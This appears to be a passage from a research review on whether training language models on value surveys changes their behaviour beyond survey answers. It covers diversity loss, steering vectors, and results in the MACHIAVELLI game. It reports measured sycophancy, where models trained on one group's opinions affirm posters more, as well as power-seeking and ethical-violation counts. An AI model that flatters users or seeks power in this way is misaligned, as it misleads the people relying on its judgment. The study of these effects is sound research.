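Training lowered the conformity ratings as intended, by 1.9 to 3.1 points depending on the model. But the Reddit verdicts moved slightly toward conformity in all three models, so a researcher who looked only at the survey would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked for this value.

Nie and colleagues suspected the wording of the conformity statements. About 75% of them contained words of restraint such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", and only 20% contained words of action such as "choose" or "pursue". For most other values, about half of the statements contained words of action. They had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements in a more active form while keeping their meaning, then trained the models again. The gains became positive, at 3.6%, 2.8% and 2.0%.

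The statements for self-direction, benevolence and universalism were also rewritten to be less active. For example, a statement that setting one's own goals in education motivates one to excel became a statement that clear goals are important for staying motivated. The gains fell in every model. For universalism in Qwen3, the gain fell from 14.6% to −11.8%.

That reversal is hard to explain if the ratings changed how much the model values universalism. Both versions trained the model to rate statements about that value 1. Less vivid wording might weaken the effect, but it shouldn't make the model judge posts as if it cared more about universalism than before. GPT-4o may have changed the meaning of some statements as well as their form. If it didn't, the model seems to have learned something closer to the wording than to the value.

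### Playing a text game

Nie and colleagues also had the models play MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which the player picks a numbered action in each scene. The instructions are to complete as many achievements and collect as many points as possible, and the benchmark records the player's harmful and power-seeking actions.

Lowering achievement reduced the game score in all three models, by 3.1 to 9.6 compared with the control. It also reduced the total number of ethical violations. These results could mean that the models value winning less, or that they have become slightly worse at the game. The trained versions scored one to two percentage points below the original models on average on a test of general knowledge, so a small loss of ability is possible.

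Lowering the survey score for power had no consistent effect on power-seeking in the game, which stayed the same for Qwen3, rose for LLaMA and fell for Falcon3. The survey statements for power mostly describe legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the game counts behavior that gains power over others, so the two tests measure different things.

### Higher scores and fewer differences between cultures

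Training on real survey answers can raise a model's survey score while making it worse at telling cultures apart. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Each prompt described a respondent's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and the models learned to give that person's answer. The researchers then tested the models on other respondents' answers about the same topics.

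They scored alignment by how close each answer was to the real respondent's. On a question with four ordered options, an answer one step away scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. For diversity, they applied the same measure to pairs of simulated people from different countries and subtracted the result from 1. Both scores are scaled to run from 0 to 100, so a diversity of 0 means that people from different countries always get the same answer.

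Alignment rose in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. Diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 before training to below 11 afterwards. Real respondents had a diversity of 37.9, but a model that gives each person the most likely answer can't be expected to match that, because the figure includes disagreement among individuals as well as between countries. Still, the lowest value after training, 0.5, means that a Jordanian and a New Zealander get practically identical answers. It came from a version of Gemma 2 whose training data left out the US and Australia.

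The two scores can move in opposite directions because a popular answer counts as correct for many respondents. Before training, the models used an average of 2.1 to 2.7 different options per question. Afterwards they used 1.1 to 1.7, compared with 3.6 among real respondents. On a question about trust in people of another nationality, about 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time.

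Zhang and colleagues explain this choice as a safe middle position close to most people's answers. By their own measure, though, always answering "trust somewhat" would have scored higher on that question, at about 0.80 compared with about 0.74 for the answer the models gave. Average alignment improved, but alignment fell for some people. For one simulated Nigerian, it fell in every model family, in the worst case from 51.5 to 37.6.

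The loss of variety extends beyond the topics used for training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that training on survey answers erased differences between countries on six World Values Survey questions left out of the training. The researchers also tried a remedy on GPT-4o, without training it. They asked it to state how a group's answers would be distributed, then drew answers from that distribution. This restored variety on one question but lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points.

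Training on survey answers can also damage a model's knowledge. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that adapting models with World Values Survey data alone could make their representations of different cultures more alike and interfere with their factual knowledge. Adding Wikipedia articles and short stories about social norms made the adapted models more distinct. The stories helped more than the articles, although the results varied. A story can show when a child in a particular country should obey and whom, details missing from a count of how many people there put obedience first.

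### Opinions learned as written replies

Among these interventions, training on written replies instead of ratings gives the strongest sign of an effect on free text. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used American opinion surveys from the Pew Research Center. A language model turned each survey question into a message that a user might send, and wrote replies that each argued for one of the survey's answers without hedging. The researchers then trained four small open models to favor the reply that matched a group's most common answer, separately for 13 groups, such as Democrats, Republicans, women and people with low incomes.

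The training carried over to new survey questions. On questions where groups disagreed, the original models picked a given group's most common answer 29.1% of the time. Preference training on that group's opinions raised this to 40.6%, while naming the group in the prompt raised it only to 30.2%. After the training, the rate of picking another group's answer fell slightly, to 28.0%.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the training also affected sycophancy. The models replied to 200 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and an LLM rated how strongly each reply affirmed the poster. The posts revealed little or nothing about the poster's politics, sex, education, income or marital status. Models trained on Republican opinions affirmed posters less than before in all four cases, while models trained on Democratic opinions affirmed them more in three of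 four.

These changes in sycophancy went in different directions. Models trained on Democratic opinions affirmed authors more but accepted their account of the conflict less. They also abandoned fewer correct factual answers when a user asked whether they were sure. Averaging all the measures can hide such changes. For 9 of the 52 models with preference training, the average hardly moved although at least one measure shifted by more than a standard deviation.

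The change in affirmation may come from survey opinions carrying over to advice about personal conflicts, rather than from sycophancy. A model that has learned a group's opinion on family duties will judge a family quarrel accordingly. For the posts on which the Democratic and Republican versions differed most, the researchers looked for the most similar training example. In both versions it was the same survey question, with opposite answers, and each model's reply argued for the side it had learned.

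But the models had learned those opinions as arguments addressed to a user, not as numbers on a scale. They also picked up the style of the training texts. When a second method trained the models only to reproduce the chosen replies, hedging fell by more than a point on a five-point scale for all 13 groups in all four models, most likely because the training replies contained no hedging for any group.

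### Steering a model's internal states

A model's position on the map can also change without training. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* shifts it by altering the numbers a network computes while it processes a prompt. The researchers ran a model on a situation followed by, for example, the secular option, then on the same situation followed by the traditional option, and subtracted the second set of internal numbers from the first. The average difference over many situations is called a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the internal numbers while the model processes a new situation pushes its choice toward the secular option, and subtracting it pushes the choice toward the traditional one.

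Combining steering vectors with a prompt brought three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters significantly closer to the survey positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, though Gemma did not do so for Denmark. However, for every unit of intended movement along one axis of the map, the models also moved 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other. Part of this is realistic, because countries' positions on the two axes are also correlated (0.47), but the coupling makes it hard to produce a model that is, for example, more tolerant but no less religious. Steering also lowered Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 60.8% to as little as 53.0%.

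One prompt in this study used the survey answers to describe a person with the typical views of the target country, with a sentence for each of the map's questions. This brought the models' choices in the scenarios closer to the country's position than just naming the country did, especially for Vietnam and India. For Llama, though, neither prompt produced a significant improvement. Even with the survey answers in its prompt, Llama did not choose accordingly, much like the models that became less consistent when told to follow their own stated rankings.

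The researchers derived the steering vectors from two-option scenarios and tested them on more scenarios of the same kind. It is uncertain, even for people, how closely choices in such scenarios match survey answers. When 65 Vietnamese respondents answered both the survey and the scenarios, their survey answers were significantly related to their choices on six of the ten topics.

### Where transfer succeeded and what remains untested

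The interventions that changed more than survey answers mostly succeeded on tasks that closely resembled the training material. Achievement statements about meeting goals affected play in a game that rewards meeting goals. Statements about doing things affected verdicts on people's actions, but statements about restraint did not. Arguments about family duties affected replies to people with family quarrels, and vectors from two-option scenarios worked on two-option scenarios. Results were mixed for power, where the survey and the game had little in common beyond the word itself.

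A developer could use this pattern by training on material that resembles the behavior they want. The pattern is less encouraging for general survey questions, because requests for advice rarely resemble them. The training experiments by Nie, Zhang and Zhao used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Larger models may more readily connect a rating with its practical consequences, or they may be better at treating a survey as a separate task.

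None of these studies trained a model on survey ratings alone, confirmed that its answers to new survey questions had moved closer to a country's, and then examined the advice it wrote. Nie and colleagues came closest, and they name open-ended advice, dialogue and long texts as the next things to test. Such an experiment could use their control condition, training one version of a model on a country's typical ratings and another on the model's own baseline ratings for the same questions. Both versions would then answer the pregnant user from the first section, with no country in the prompt, and readers from that country would compare the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

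Testing several versions of the model with different amounts of training would show whether the advice keeps changing as the survey score rises. The Reddit verdicts cannot rule out that the model simply became stricter or blunter with everyone. Testing it on requests unrelated to the trained values would show whether it did.
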